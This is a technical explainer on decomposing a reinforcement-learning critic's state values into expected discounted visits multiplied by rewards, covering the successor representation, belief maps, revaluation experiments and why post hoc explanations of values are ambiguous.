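# Explaining a critic's state values as expected visits multiplied by reward: belief maps and successor features

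## How a state's value splits into future visits and rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Many agents contain a critic, a learned function that takes in the agent's present situation and outputs a single number, an estimate of the total reward still to come. The number doesn't show what makes up that total, but under certain conditions the value of a situation can be split exactly. It equals the sum, over all situations, of the expected number of future visits to each, discounted for delay, multiplied by the reward there. Several methods use this identity to explain critics, but determining what such an explanation has to match is harder than understanding the identity.

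### States, rewards and values

A state describes the agent's situation at one time step. In each state the agent takes an action, and its rule for choosing actions is its policy, written π. The environment then returns a new state and a number called the reward. The standard theory assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

The usual way to add up rewards that arrive at different times is the discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the value V(s) of a state as the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows its policy. The state-action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in s and then follows the policy. A critic is a learned estimate of either quantity.

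Suppose an agent starts beside a key, goes to a door, and then enters a vault, where the episode (one run of the task from start to finish) ends. The reward is 10 at the vault and 0 at the key and the door, and the discount is 0.9. The value of the vault is 10. The door is one step earlier, so its value is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the value of the key is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Q-values follow the same arithmetic. If the agent could idle beside the key for one step before carrying on, idling would have a Q-value of 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. Moving to the door has a Q-value of 8.1, so an agent that compared the two would move.

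*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) contrasts two ways that agents use critics. An agent trained with DQN, a method for learning to play video games from screen images, picks the action with the highest Q-value. In PPO and TD3, a separate component called the actor chooses the actions, and the critic's estimates help train it.

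### How bootstrapping loses the reward's origin

One way to train a critic is to wait. The Monte Carlo method runs an episode to its end, adds up the discounted rewards and moves the estimate towards that total. The totals vary a great deal from run to run, as Murphy points out, because each one sums many random rewards, and the critic learns nothing until the episode is over. Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, works from single steps instead. After a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, the rule is

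V(s) ← V(s) + η [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

The learning rate η sets how far the estimate moves toward its target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Researchers call this bootstrapping because part of the target comes from the critic's own estimates.

If the critic starts at zero everywhere and η is 1, so that each update sets an estimate equal to its target, the agent's first episode along the chain changes only the vault's estimate, to 10. In the second episode, the step from door to vault raises the door's estimate to 9. In the third, the key's estimate rises to 8.1. Murphy works through a similar example, a corridor with a reward of 1 at its end, in which values of 1, 0.9 and 0.81 also spread back one state per episode.

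The update that gave the key its value used the key's own reward of 0, the discount of 0.9, and the door's estimate of 9. It did not use the vault or the figure 10, so the final update at the key would have been the same if the door itself had given a reward of 9 and ended the episode. The source of a value is even harder to trace in realistic training, where the learning rate is well below 1 and each estimate blends targets from many moments, when the neighbouring estimates were different.

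*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) describes the Q-value as a bottleneck because it measures how good an action is but leaves out how or why the agent came to that estimate. Towers and colleagues illustrate this with a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. Nobody could tell from these two numbers that going up yields one late reward and going down yields a series of smaller ones. Their critic instead outputs a list of discounted expected rewards, one for each future time step. The list for "up" is 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26, and the list for "down" is 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81. Each list adds up to its Q-value, though other lists could have the same sum.

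That is a split by time. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) also splits Q-values by time, to explain when a policy collects its rewards. Towers and colleagues credit Juozapaitis and colleagues with a split by kind of reward, which would separate coins from chests without showing when the agent collects either. A split by state shows which states the agent's expected reward comes from, and it requires a count of future visits.

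### The successor representation

Peter Dayan introduced such a count in 1993, under the name successor representation. According to Gershman, Moore and colleagues, in *The successor representation and temporal context*, its purpose was to help an agent generalise between states with similar successors. Blier, Tallec and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values*, write it as a matrix M with one row and one column for every state:

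M(s, s′) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s ]

The indicator 1(sₜ = s′) equals 1 if the agent is in s′ at step t and 0 otherwise. M(s, s′) is therefore the expected discounted number of visits to s′ by an agent that starts in s, or the occupancy of s′ for short. The starting moment counts as a visit at full weight. For the key, door and vault the matrix is:

| Starting from | Visits to key | Visits to door | Visits to vault |
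|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Door | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Vault | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The general formula follows from the one-step transition probabilities. Let P be the matrix whose entry P(s, s′) is the probability that the agent, under its policy, moves from s to s′ in one step. The powers of P give the probabilities for longer trips: Pᵗ covers t steps. Adding up the discounted chances of being in each state at each time gives

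M = I + γP + γ²P² + γ³P³ + …

where I, the identity matrix, stands for the visit at the start. Every term after the first contains a factor γP. Taking it out leaves the original series inside the bracket:

M = I + γP (I + γP + γ²P² + …) = I + γPM

In words, the visits from a state are the present visit plus the discounted visits from wherever the agent goes next. Moving γPM to the left gives (I − γP)M = I, and so

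M = (I − γP)⁻¹

The inverse exists because a discount below 1 makes the series converge. In the chain, P has a 1 from key to door, a 1 from door to vault, and a row of zeros for the vault, where the episode ends. The term γ²P² has one nonzero entry, 0.81 from key to vault, and all later terms are zero. The first three terms sum to the table above.

To get from visits to value, write r(s) for the reward at state s. The value of s sums, over all future times, the discounted probability of each state times the reward there. Summing over times first and states second turns the probabilities into occupancies:

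V(s) = Σₛ′ M(s, s′) r(s′), or V = Mr

The key's row gives 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. The usual recursion for values, V = r + γPV, gives the same result because its solution, V = (I − γP)⁻¹r, multiplies the rewards by the same inverse.

Blier and colleagues explain that each column of M is the value function for a reward of 1 at one state and 0 everywhere else. The vault's column, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, reproduces the values in Murphy's corridor. The value function for any other set of rewards is a weighted sum of these columns. If the door began to pay 5, the key's value would rise to 0.9 × 5 + 0.81 × 10 = 12.6, with no new learning about where the agent goes. Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues (2024), in *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation*, describe this as a clean factorisation of value into transition information and reward information, and they also stress that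 it lets one evaluate a policy on rewards not used in training.

Sources differ in two conventions. Wiltzer and colleagues multiply the occupancies by 1 − γ, which turns each row into a probability distribution when the process never ends. Without that factor, such a row sums to 1/(1 − γ), or 10 at a discount of 0.9. The key's row sums to only 2.71 because the episode stops; an added end state with no reward and no exit would account for the other 7.29. Murphy starts the count at the next state, so that M = P(I − γP)⁻¹, as do Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) in *Predictive representations*. The key's row then becomes 0, 1, 0.9, and its value becomes 9, because each reward is discounted for one fewer step.

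### Learning the visits from experience

An agent rarely has P to hand. It can learn M in the way it learns V, by bootstrapping, with a visit in place of a reward. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) gives the rule for a step from s to s′, which applies to every state j at once:

M(s, j) ← M(s, j) + η [ 1(s = j) + γM(s′, j) − M(s, j) ]

With M at zero to begin with and a learning rate of 1, the key's row fills in as follows.

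| After episode | Occupancies from the key (key, door, vault) | Multiplied by rewards 0, 0, 10 | Critic's value of the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0.9, 0.81 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

The last two columns agree at every stage, even when both are wrong. Blier and colleagues prove that, with a table entry for each state and deterministic rewards, learning M by TD and multiplying by the rewards is equivalent to learning V by TD directly. Belief maps, which record occupancies alongside a critic as it trains, build on this result. The equivalence fails once a neural network replaces the table, because changing the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others.

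M lies between a critic and a full model of the environment. Carvalho and colleagues compare the three by what each one stores. A model stores individual transitions, and an agent can run it forward to answer almost any question about the future, given enough computing time. A value function stores only how much reward to expect, with each sequence of rewards reduced to its sum. M stores how often the agent will visit each state, but not the individual transitions.

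An occupancy doesn't separate how likely a visit is from how soon it happens, which matters to anyone who reads it as an explanation. An occupancy of 0.81 can stand for a certain visit two steps from now, as in the chain, or for a visit on the next step with a probability of 0.9. Each row also averages over possible futures. Wiltzer and colleagues describe a T-shaped maze in which the policy turns back, right or left with probabilities of 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. The occupancies average the three journeys in those proportions, although no single run looks like that average.

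### Conditions on the policy and the reward

M is specific to one policy. Suppose the agent at the door goes on to the vault half the time and back to the key the other half. The occupancies from the key change from 1, 0.9 and 0.81 to about 1.68, 1.51 and 0.68, and the key's value drops to 6.81, although no reward has changed. Murphy reproduces a larger case from Carvalho and colleagues, a maze in which the occupancy of a neighbouring square is 5.97 under a random policy, which keeps returning to it, and 1.0 under the best policy, which passes through once. For a square further along the route to the goal, the occupancy rises from 0.16 to 0.66. An agent's policy changes throughout training, so occupancies learned under an old policy can be badly wrong for a new one. M can be reused when the rewards change, but Mr then gives the value of continuing with the old policy, which may no longer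 be the best one.

The reward must also be a function of whatever the table counts. Suppose kicking the door open gives a reward of −2 and unlocking it gives 0. A table with one entry for the door then has no single reward to multiply by. One fix is to average the rewards. If the policy kicks half the time, the door's expected reward is −1 and the total is correct, but the penalty for kicking is attributed to the door. A better fix is to count pairs of state and action, as Yau and colleagues do. They assume that the reward is a deterministic function of the pair. If the reward at a state is random, V = Mr still holds when r contains the expected reward.

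Some rewards depend on more than the present state and action. In Murphy's example from the video game Minecraft, a single moment of play may not show whether an agent has carried out an instruction such as shearing a sheep for its wool. The split then needs a state that includes the relevant history.

A task with 10,000 states needs a table of 100 million occupancies, and an agent that sees camera images has too many states to list. Successor features avoid this problem by predicting a short list of properties of future states instead of the states themselves.

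### Why people want the split

Yau and colleagues aim to help with debugging and diagnosis. If a critic gives a poor action a high value, the total alone doesn't explain the mistake, but a breakdown might show that the value depends on a state the agent can no longer reach. They also want to explain single actions by their intended outcomes. They argue that most earlier work on explaining these agents borrowed its tools from image classification, and so identified the features of the present scene that drive an action rather than what the agent expects the action to achieve. They cite an estimate by the psychologist Bertram Malle that around 70% of everyday explanations appeal to intent.

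Another reason to split the value is to tell whether an agent values a state for itself or for what it leads to. In the chain, the key is worth 8.1 only because it leads to later reward. If an agent instead received 8.1 for touching the key and nothing afterwards, its critic would output the same value.

Mistaking a state's value for its reward can have large consequences. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a task with three states: a common state with reward 0, a stepping stone with reward −1, and a goal with a large reward. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the common state, where it usually has to wait a long time. The stepping stone has a high value because it leads to the goal. Suppose the designer mistakes a little of that value for reward and gives the stepping stone a twentieth of the goal's reward. If the wait is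 long enough, the best policy under this faulty reward function is to stay on the stepping stone forever. Under the true reward function, that policy receives −1 at every step, which is the worst possible average. Splitting the critic's values would not prevent this, because the error is in the reward function, but the example shows why a high value at a stepping stone should be checked.

Agents also come to pursue means as ends when the reward function is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents in mazes where opening a chest used up a key and only opening chests gave reward. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so an agent did well by collecting every key it could. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests,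 which only delayed their reward. Their behaviour in training would have given little warning of this. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which uses a similar environment, treats most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests as nearly useless for distinguishing an agent that values only chests from one that also values keys. Most levels with 10 keys and 3 chests distinguish them, because the agent that also values keys makes long detours to collect them.

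A related pull appears in agents built on language models, which need not have a critic. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent used a key correctly whenever a locked door required one, but it also picked up a useless key in 17% of runs. The paper conjectures that the model had absorbed the link between keys and progress from games, though counts of behaviour cannot settle whether that is the cause.

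In agents that do have a critic, the actor and critic can learn different stand-ins for the same goal. Langosco and colleagues report this in a platform game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. The actor learned to move right, while the critic learned to attach value to a location. A correct count of the places such an agent will visit describes what the actor does, but it may not explain the critic's value estimates.

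## Three things a decomposition could be faithful to

A decomposition of a critic's value into expected visits and rewards can be faithful to any of three things: the states the agent will visit under its policy, the experiences and updates from which the critic learned the value, or the computation a network performs when it outputs the value. A decomposition can match one of these and miss the others, so calling it faithful means little without saying which one is meant. Faithfulness is also separate from consistency, which means that the expected visits, multiplied by the rewards, add up to the critic's output.

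Papers often don't distinguish between these targets. Yau and colleagues first describe their belief maps as showing what the agent learned in training rather than how it behaves at test time, which makes the training record the target. Later they write that a map with random starting values will converge to the true visit counts and so represent the agent's behaviour accurately, which is a claim about the real future. They also want to infer the agent's "implicit estimate" of future states, which could be read as a claim about the network's computation, but they rule this out in the next paragraph: "We do not try to understand the internal computations that led our agent" to a particular Q-value.

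In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) found a similar confusion in work that divides credit among the features of the agent's current state. They distinguish between an agent's behaviour, its outcomes and the predictions of those outcomes, and argue that earlier papers often left unclear which they were explaining. In their terms, the real future is an outcome and a critic's value is a prediction. Anyone explaining a prediction must still choose whether to explain where it came from or how the network produces it.

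### A critic trained on unrepresentative data

Suppose an agent walks from a key to a door, which leads to a vault with probability 0.9 and to a storeroom with probability 0.1. The vault gives a reward of 10 and the storeroom gives 2. The episode ends in either room, and the discount is 0.9. An engineer trains the critic repeatedly on the same ten stored episodes until its estimates stop changing. By chance, five of those episodes ended in the storeroom. Both rooms are two steps from the key, so each room's occupancy is 0.81 times the probability of ending up there.

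| Source of the probabilities | Occupancy of vault | Occupancy of storeroom | Value of the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real future | 0.729 | 0.081 | 7.452 |
| Training record | 0.405 | 0.405 | 4.86 |

The critic outputs 4.86. Predicting where the agent will go requires the real occupancies, while explaining why the critic's estimate is so low requires the occupancies from the training record. Neither set describes how the critic produces 4.86. If the critic is a table, it looks up a stored number without using any occupancies.

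Yau and colleagues created this situation on purpose by training a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of experiences. They list other reasons why learned values may disagree with simulated futures. The test environment may differ from the training environment, especially when it contains other agents whose behaviour changes. The learning method may have a systematic bias. The replay buffer, a store of past experience on which an agent trains repeatedly, may also distort the learned values. They specifically mention hindsight experience replay, which relabels past episodes as if the agent had been aiming for whatever it happened to reach.

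### Comparing with the real future

To test a table of occupancies against the real future, one can run the policy many times from the same state, discount each visit for delay and average the counts. With 100 runs from the key, the estimate for the vault would typically differ from 0.729 by about 0.02, easily accurate enough to reject 0.405. But Carvalho and colleagues warn that the number of runs needed to evaluate a policy this way grows exponentially with the length of the journey.

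If the transition probabilities are known, dynamic programming avoids the sampling. It starts with any table M and repeatedly replaces it with I + γPM until the entries stop changing. The result is exact for the P used, so the tester has to decide which policy and which environment P should describe. Many agents take random actions to explore during training and stop doing so afterwards, so their occupancies differ between the two phases.

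The critic plays no part in this test. A table could pass it perfectly while the critic's values were far from correct.

### Removing a reward and retraining

The test for the training record is to remove a reward from the training data, train a new critic and measure how much the value changes. In the example, the engineer sets the storeroom's reward to 0 in every stored episode. The new critic gives the key a value of 4.05, which is 0.81 lower. The occupancies from the training record predict this fall exactly, because 0.405 × 2 = 0.81. The real occupancies predict a fall of only 0.081 × 2 = 0.162.

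This has a precedent in off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's value from data that a different policy gathered. *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (2020) defines a transition's influence as the change in the value estimate when that transition is removed from the data. The definition applies to both the policy's overall value and the Q-value of a single state and action.

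Deleting a transition removes its reward but also changes the visits. If the engineer deletes one of the five moves from door to storeroom, five moves to the vault and four to the storeroom remain, and the key's value rises from 4.86 to 5.22. If the engineer instead keeps the move and sets the reward to 0 on that one visit, the value falls to about 4.70. A decomposition into visits and rewards predicts the effect of changing the reward with the visits held fixed, so it should be judged by the second test.

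Retraining must also reuse the same experiences in the same order. If the agent gathered its own data after a reward was removed, it would behave differently, and the change in value would include the effects of the new behaviour. Q-learning is harder to test even with fixed data, because its updates use the next action with the highest estimated value, and removing a reward can change which action that is. When the removal leaves those choices unchanged, belief maps recorded with a tabular critic provably pass the test.

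### Changing the reward after training

Suppose instead that the engineer leaves the critic unchanged and raises the storeroom's reward from 2 to 20 after training. With the new rewards written r′ and the occupancies taken from the training record, the product Mr′ is 0.405 × 10 + 0.405 × 20 = 12.15. The frozen critic still outputs 4.86, because its parameters have not changed and its input, the state, does not include the new reward. The critic therefore cannot be computing the product of M and the current rewards.

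This result is consistent with the retraining test, which the same occupancies passed, because the reward changes at a different time in each. Occupancies from the training record correctly predict what the critic would have learned from other rewards, but once learning has stopped, changing the reward has no effect on the critic.

This settles the question for a table that stores one number per state. A neural network, however, could contain something like M in one layer, a copy of the old rewards in another, and a step that multiplies them. Changing the reward in the environment would not change that copy, so a researcher would have to intervene inside the network to test for it. If the network multiplies occupancies by stored rewards, raising its internal occupancy for the storeroom by 0.1 should raise the output by 0.2, and changing its stored reward for the storeroom from 2 to 20 should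 raise the output by 7.29.

### Reward and transition revaluation in people

Long before anyone tried to explain a critic, psychologists changed rewards after training to find out what animals learn. In the usual experiment, which Carvalho and colleagues describe, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less desirable, for example by feeding the rat until it is full, and tests whether it still presses the lever when no food follows. After moderate training, rats tend to press less, which suggests that they take the food's present value into account. After extensive training, they tend to keep pressing, as they would if the value of pressing were stored as a single number.

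A rat that presses less could be using a full model of the environment or a stored table of occupancies, since both respond to a change in reward. Momennejad and colleagues designed an experiment in 2017 to separate them. People learned two sequences of three pictures. One ran from picture 1 through 3 to 5 and paid $10, and the other ran from 2 through 4 to 6 and paid $1. In a second phase the sequences began at the middle pictures, so nobody saw pictures 1 and 2 again, and one thing changed. In reward revaluation the two payments swapped places. In transition revaluation the payments stayed where they were, but picture 3 now led to 6 and picture 4 to 5. Finally the participants said which starting picture they preferred. Picture 2 was now the better choice in both conditions, but the three ways of computing value disagree about it:

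| Method of valuing pictures 1 and 2 | After the payments swap | After the transitions swap |
|---|---|---|
| Stored values | 10 and 1 | 10 and 1 |
| Stored occupancies × current rewards | 1 and 10 | 10 and 1 |
| Full model, run forward | 1 and 10 | 1 and 10 |

Stored occupancies give the wrong answer after the transitions swap because they still link picture 1 to picture 5. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, which reuses the task, notes that researchers had traditionally treated adjustment in either condition as a sign of model-based learning.

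The analysis of the first experiment covered 58 people, who each played 20 games: eight with reward revaluation, eight with transition revaluation and four in which nothing changed. The researchers measured how far each person's preference moved towards the newly better picture. Preferences moved further after reward revaluation than after transition revaluation (t(57) = 2.89, p < 0.01). They also moved further after transition revaluation than in the unchanged games (t(57) = 9.05, p < 0.001), where the average shift did not differ significantly from zero. People took longest to answer after transition revaluation.

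Stored values and a full model each predict equal scores in the two conditions, so neither they nor any mixture of them can explain the gap. Stored occupancies predict a gap, but they predict no adjustment when transitions change. A mixture of occupancies and a full model fit best.

A second experiment addressed the objection that people might simply be worse at learning new transitions than new rewards. The task was to choose a path through the rooms of a castle to a final reward. The researchers recruited 115 people online and excluded 27 who failed to learn it. The experiment added a condition called policy revaluation, in which a large new reward made a different choice best in one of the middle rooms. Only rewards changed, but occupancies learned under the old choice were out of date.

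The odds that a person switched their first choice were about 2.2 times as high after reward revaluation as after transition revaluation, and about 1.9 times as high as after policy revaluation. The transition and policy conditions did not differ significantly. Outdated occupancies explain the poor results in both conditions, whereas trouble learning transitions cannot explain the result in the policy condition, where the transitions stayed the same.

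The evidence that people store occupancies is still indirect, because it comes from choices and response times. The researchers acknowledge that people might correct stored occupancies by replaying remembered sequences between phases. If so, their partial success after transition revaluation would not require a full model at the moment of choice. An experimenter studying a critic can change the reward and read the values directly from its output, without inferring them from choices.

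### Revaluation in artificial agents

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, built a version of the test for artificial agents. In one of their tasks an agent learns to cross a grid of 25 by 4 squares with an exit worth 4 at one end and an exit worth 2 at the other. The better exit then drops to 1, and the agent trains only in a small zone around it, which it cannot leave without ending the episode. Afterwards the researchers let the agent train on the whole grid and measure how long it takes to head reliably for the other exit from the middle. Q-learning lost the equivalent of about 39,500 training steps. A method that learned a model of the transitions and replanned from it lost none, even when it learned its model at a tenth of the usual rate.

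A failure here could have more than one cause, because the best route changes along with the reward. An agent with stored occupancies would correctly lower its value for the old exit, but from most of the grid its occupancies would include no visits to the other exit, because its old policy never went there. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar failure. One method in the paper learned to predict where the agent would be two steps later. It could not adapt because those predictions depended on the policy the agent had followed in training. A method that predicted one step ahead and updated randomly chosen states did adapt.

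Wan and colleagues also found that PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents that learn models of their environment from images, adapted poorly. Having a model did not guarantee that an agent would adjust the rest of its behaviour when a reward changed. Van Seijen and colleagues caution that similar behaviour can come from very different internal processes. To explain a critic, it is cleaner to hold the policy fixed and compare value estimates than to see whether the agent finds a new route.

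### An intervention inside a language model

The closest thing to a causal test for occupancies in a large network was done on a language model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 70B a long list of names produced by a random walk on a hidden graph and had it predict each next name. The graph had three clusters of five nodes, a few links between clusters, and no rewards. They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a small number of active features, to look for quantities the model might represent.

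The best-matching feature had a correlation of 0.62 with the graph's successor representation, compared with 0.49 for the graph's table of one-step transitions. Features also tracked the error signal that TD learning would use to update the successor representation, with a correlation of up to 0.60. Switching off the feature that best matched this error reduced the model's accuracy at predicting the next name from 24.3% to 18.9%. Each node has only about four neighbours, so even a perfect predictor would be right about a quarter of the time, which makes this drop larger than it looks. Switching off the feature also made later layers match the successor representation less well and distorted how they represented the clusters.

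This is better evidence about computation than a correlation, since changing one internal quantity damaged both the later representation and the prediction. But the feature Demircan and colleagues switched off resembled the learning signal, and they did not change the occupancy of a particular node to see whether the output moved by the right amount. The task also had no rewards, so the experiment could not show whether the model multiplies occupancies by rewards to get a value. They note that their autoencoders are specific to each task and that they have not worked out the circuit that produces these features.

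### Why adding up is not enough

In the storeroom example, the occupancies from the training record are consistent with the critic, since 0.405 × 10 + 0.405 × 2 = 4.86, but the real occupancies give 7.452. Whenever a critic is wrong, a table that uses the real rewards can't be both consistent with the critic and faithful to the real future. Real visits multiplied by real rewards add up to the real value, so a table that adds up to the critic's value instead must have the visits wrong.

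Consistency is no evidence of how the critic computes its values either, because anyone can calculate a table that adds up to the critic's output without looking inside it. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, argue that predicted futures may not explain an agent's preference, since the agent may not use them. They make the same objection to explanations based on simulated runs. Yet their own definition of a "sound" explanation requires only that differences in the predicted features, each multiplied by a weight, add up to the difference between two Q-values. Some set of weights always meets this requirement unless the predictions for the two actions are identical. Their explanations are tied to the agent by the design of its network, which calculates Q-values from the predictions.

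Research on feature attribution, which divides a model's output among its inputs, also gives reason for caution. Many attribution methods are "complete", meaning that the shares add up to the difference between the output and some baseline. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that methods that are both complete and linear can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The theorems concern present inputs and do not transfer directly to future states. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the exact question first. Evaluating the model repeatedly can then work better than a more complex attribution method.

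Consistency doesn't identify the training record either. A table that gives the vault an occupancy of 0.486 and the storeroom an occupancy of 0 also adds up to 4.86, as do many others. According to that table, the storeroom's reward contributes nothing to the value of the key, but removing that reward and retraining lowers the value by 0.81.

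## Can expected outcomes be recovered from values alone?

Many occupancy tables add up to the same critic output, so explaining a trained critic requires a way to choose between them. Yau and colleagues argued that the trained agent offers no way to choose, and that the information "must be collected in conjunction with training the agent". Their proof supports a weaker claim, but a different example supports most of the original one.

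### The theorem and its example

According to their Theorem 1, "value ambiguity" makes a post hoc interpretation impossible in any environment with more than one optimal policy. The proof relies on the assumption that a post hoc method has only the trained agent's values to work from. Two optimal policies must give a state the same value, but they may take the agent through different states. If they do, one cannot tell from the value which future the agent expects.

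The proof uses one small environment without discounting. The agent starts in s₀, where action a₀ leads to s₁ and action a₁ leads to s₂, and neither move brings a reward. From s₁, a₀ pays 2 and a₁ pays 1. From s₂ the payments are the other way round. The episode then ends. Once Q-learning has converged, the agent has these values:

| State | Q-value of a₀ | Q-value of a₁ |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | 2 | 2 |
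| s₁ | 2 | 1 |
| s₂ | 1 | 2 |

The best continuation has a return of 2 through either state, so V(s₀) is 2 whichever path the agent expects to take. Yau and colleagues conclude that nobody can infer the path from this value. They add that the example rules out the shortcut of training a second model to predict an agent's behaviour from that of earlier agents with similar Q-values.

### Where the ambiguity lies

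A conference reviewer of the paper by Yau and colleagues objected that the theorem says post hoc interpretation is never possible when several optimal policies exist, but the proof gives a single counterexample, which shows only that it is not always possible. The reviewer thought that even this weaker result cast doubt on the usefulness of post hoc explanations. The researchers conceded in reply that correct post hoc interpretations are sometimes possible, and restated the theorem to say that no general method can be right in every case.

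Post hoc interpretation works in Yau and colleagues' own example, provided that the explainer has the whole Q-table and knows where each action leads. After a₀ the agent is in s₁, where it prefers a₀ by 2 to 1. After a₁ it is in s₂, where it prefers a₁ by the same margin. The explainer can therefore trace the path that follows each action and see which future states would change if the agent took one action instead of the other, a contrastive question that Yau and colleagues call impossible to answer.

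Only the agent's choice in s₀ remains undetermined. It depends on how the agent breaks ties, which is part of its policy. The choice is ambiguous because the two actions are tied and V(s₀) reduces them to one number.

A longer chain makes the tie harder to resolve. Suppose the agent reaches s₀ from an earlier state. Each update to the earlier state's value used the higher estimate at s₀ at the time, which may sometimes have been the estimate for a₀ and sometimes the one for a₁. The earlier value ends up at 2 either way. Yau and colleagues mention this version only briefly, but it is the more serious problem, because the agent's tie-breaking rule shows where it will go now, which may differ from the path that produced the 2 during training.

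### Two training sets with the same Q-table

The ambiguity can also arise when there is only one policy. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) proved that tabular Q-learning on a fixed set of stored transitions converges to the optimal values of an environment whose transition probabilities are the frequencies in the data, as in the storeroom example. Two sets of data can therefore imply different environments that have the same values.

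Suppose the agent walks from the key to a door that leads to an east room or a west room with equal probability. Each room gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, the discount is 0.9, and the agent has only one action in each state. One engineer trains a critic on ten stored episodes, nine of which ended in the east room. Another trains a critic on ten episodes, nine of which ended in the west room. Both critics converge to 10 for each room, 9 for the door and 8.1 for the key.

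| Source of the probabilities | Occupancy of east room | Occupancy of west room | Value of the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training set | 0.729 | 0.081 | 8.1 |
| Second training set | 0.081 | 0.729 | 8.1 |
| Real environment | 0.405 | 0.405 | 8.1 |

The two Q-tables are identical, so a method that takes only the Q-table as input must give the same answer for both critics and be wrong about at least one. Knowing the real transitions doesn't help, because simulating the real environment gives the last row, which matches neither training set.

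The same example also answers the reviewer's question about what Yau and colleagues could offer beyond forward simulation. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, had proposed a method that simulates the trained policy with the environment's transition function, or with a learned model if no explicit function is available. The method then translates the visited states into terms a user would recognise, such as being next to a trap, and compares them with the results of an alternative policy the user asks about. This shows the policy's future under the chosen model. With an accurate model, it would not reveal that nine tenths of the first critic's 8.1 came from the east room.

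The rooms need not be worth exactly the same. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) constructed two environments in which the same action leads to states of slightly different worth. They proved that no method can reliably tell them apart once the errors in the Q-values may be as large as half the difference. If the west room paid 9.9, a door that always led east would be worth 9 and a door that always led west would be worth 8.91. A critic's estimate of 8.955 would fit both equally well.

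### Counting the free directions

The size of the ambiguity follows from linear algebra. Take an environment with n states and a list of rewards r that are not all zero. Each row m of an occupancy table has n entries, and consistency with the critic imposes a single equation on them:

m · r = V(s)

Adding any list of changes d with d · r = 0 to the row leaves the value unchanged. These lists form a space of n − 1 dimensions, so the table's n rows have n(n − 1) free directions in total.

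In the earlier storeroom example, the rewards at the key, door, vault and storeroom were 0, 0, 10 and 2. The value leaves three directions free in each row. Visits to the key and the door can each change by any amount because neither state has a reward. The third direction trades one visit to the vault for five visits to the storeroom. Vault and storeroom occupancies of 0.486 and 0 gave the same total as 0.405 and 0.405 because the extra 0.081 visits to the vault made up for the 0.405 lost visits to the storeroom. With 10,000 states, each row would have 9,999 free directions.

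Many of these tables describe impossible futures. Occupancies cannot be negative, and each row must sum to 1/(1 − γ) if the table includes an end state where the agent remains forever. The fixed sum removes one more direction in which a row can vary, unless every state has the same reward. Occasionally these constraints leave only one possible answer. For example, if the best room gives a reward of 10 and the door's value implies an expected reward of exactly 10, the agent must expect to reach that room.

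A value between the extremes can be consistent with different expected outcomes, even when no two states are worth the same. Suppose the door leads to three rooms with rewards of 10, 6 and 2. The expected reward is 6 if the door is certain to lead to the second room, but also if it is equally likely to lead to either of the other two. Letcher and colleagues generalised this example by proving that, for some environments with four or more states, the Q-values for a single reward function cannot identify the transitions, even when they are known for every policy at every discount.

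Different models of an environment can also lead to the same values, which can help designers of agents that plan with a model. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) call two models value equivalent if they produce the same value updates for a chosen set of policies and functions. They argue that an agent with limited capacity should learn a model that is value equivalent to the environment and ignore other details. Someone explaining the agent's values may need those details to work out which states it expects to visit.

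### Information that removes the ambiguity

An explainer that knows the policy and the transition probabilities can compute the whole table from M = (I − γP)⁻¹, without using the critic's values.

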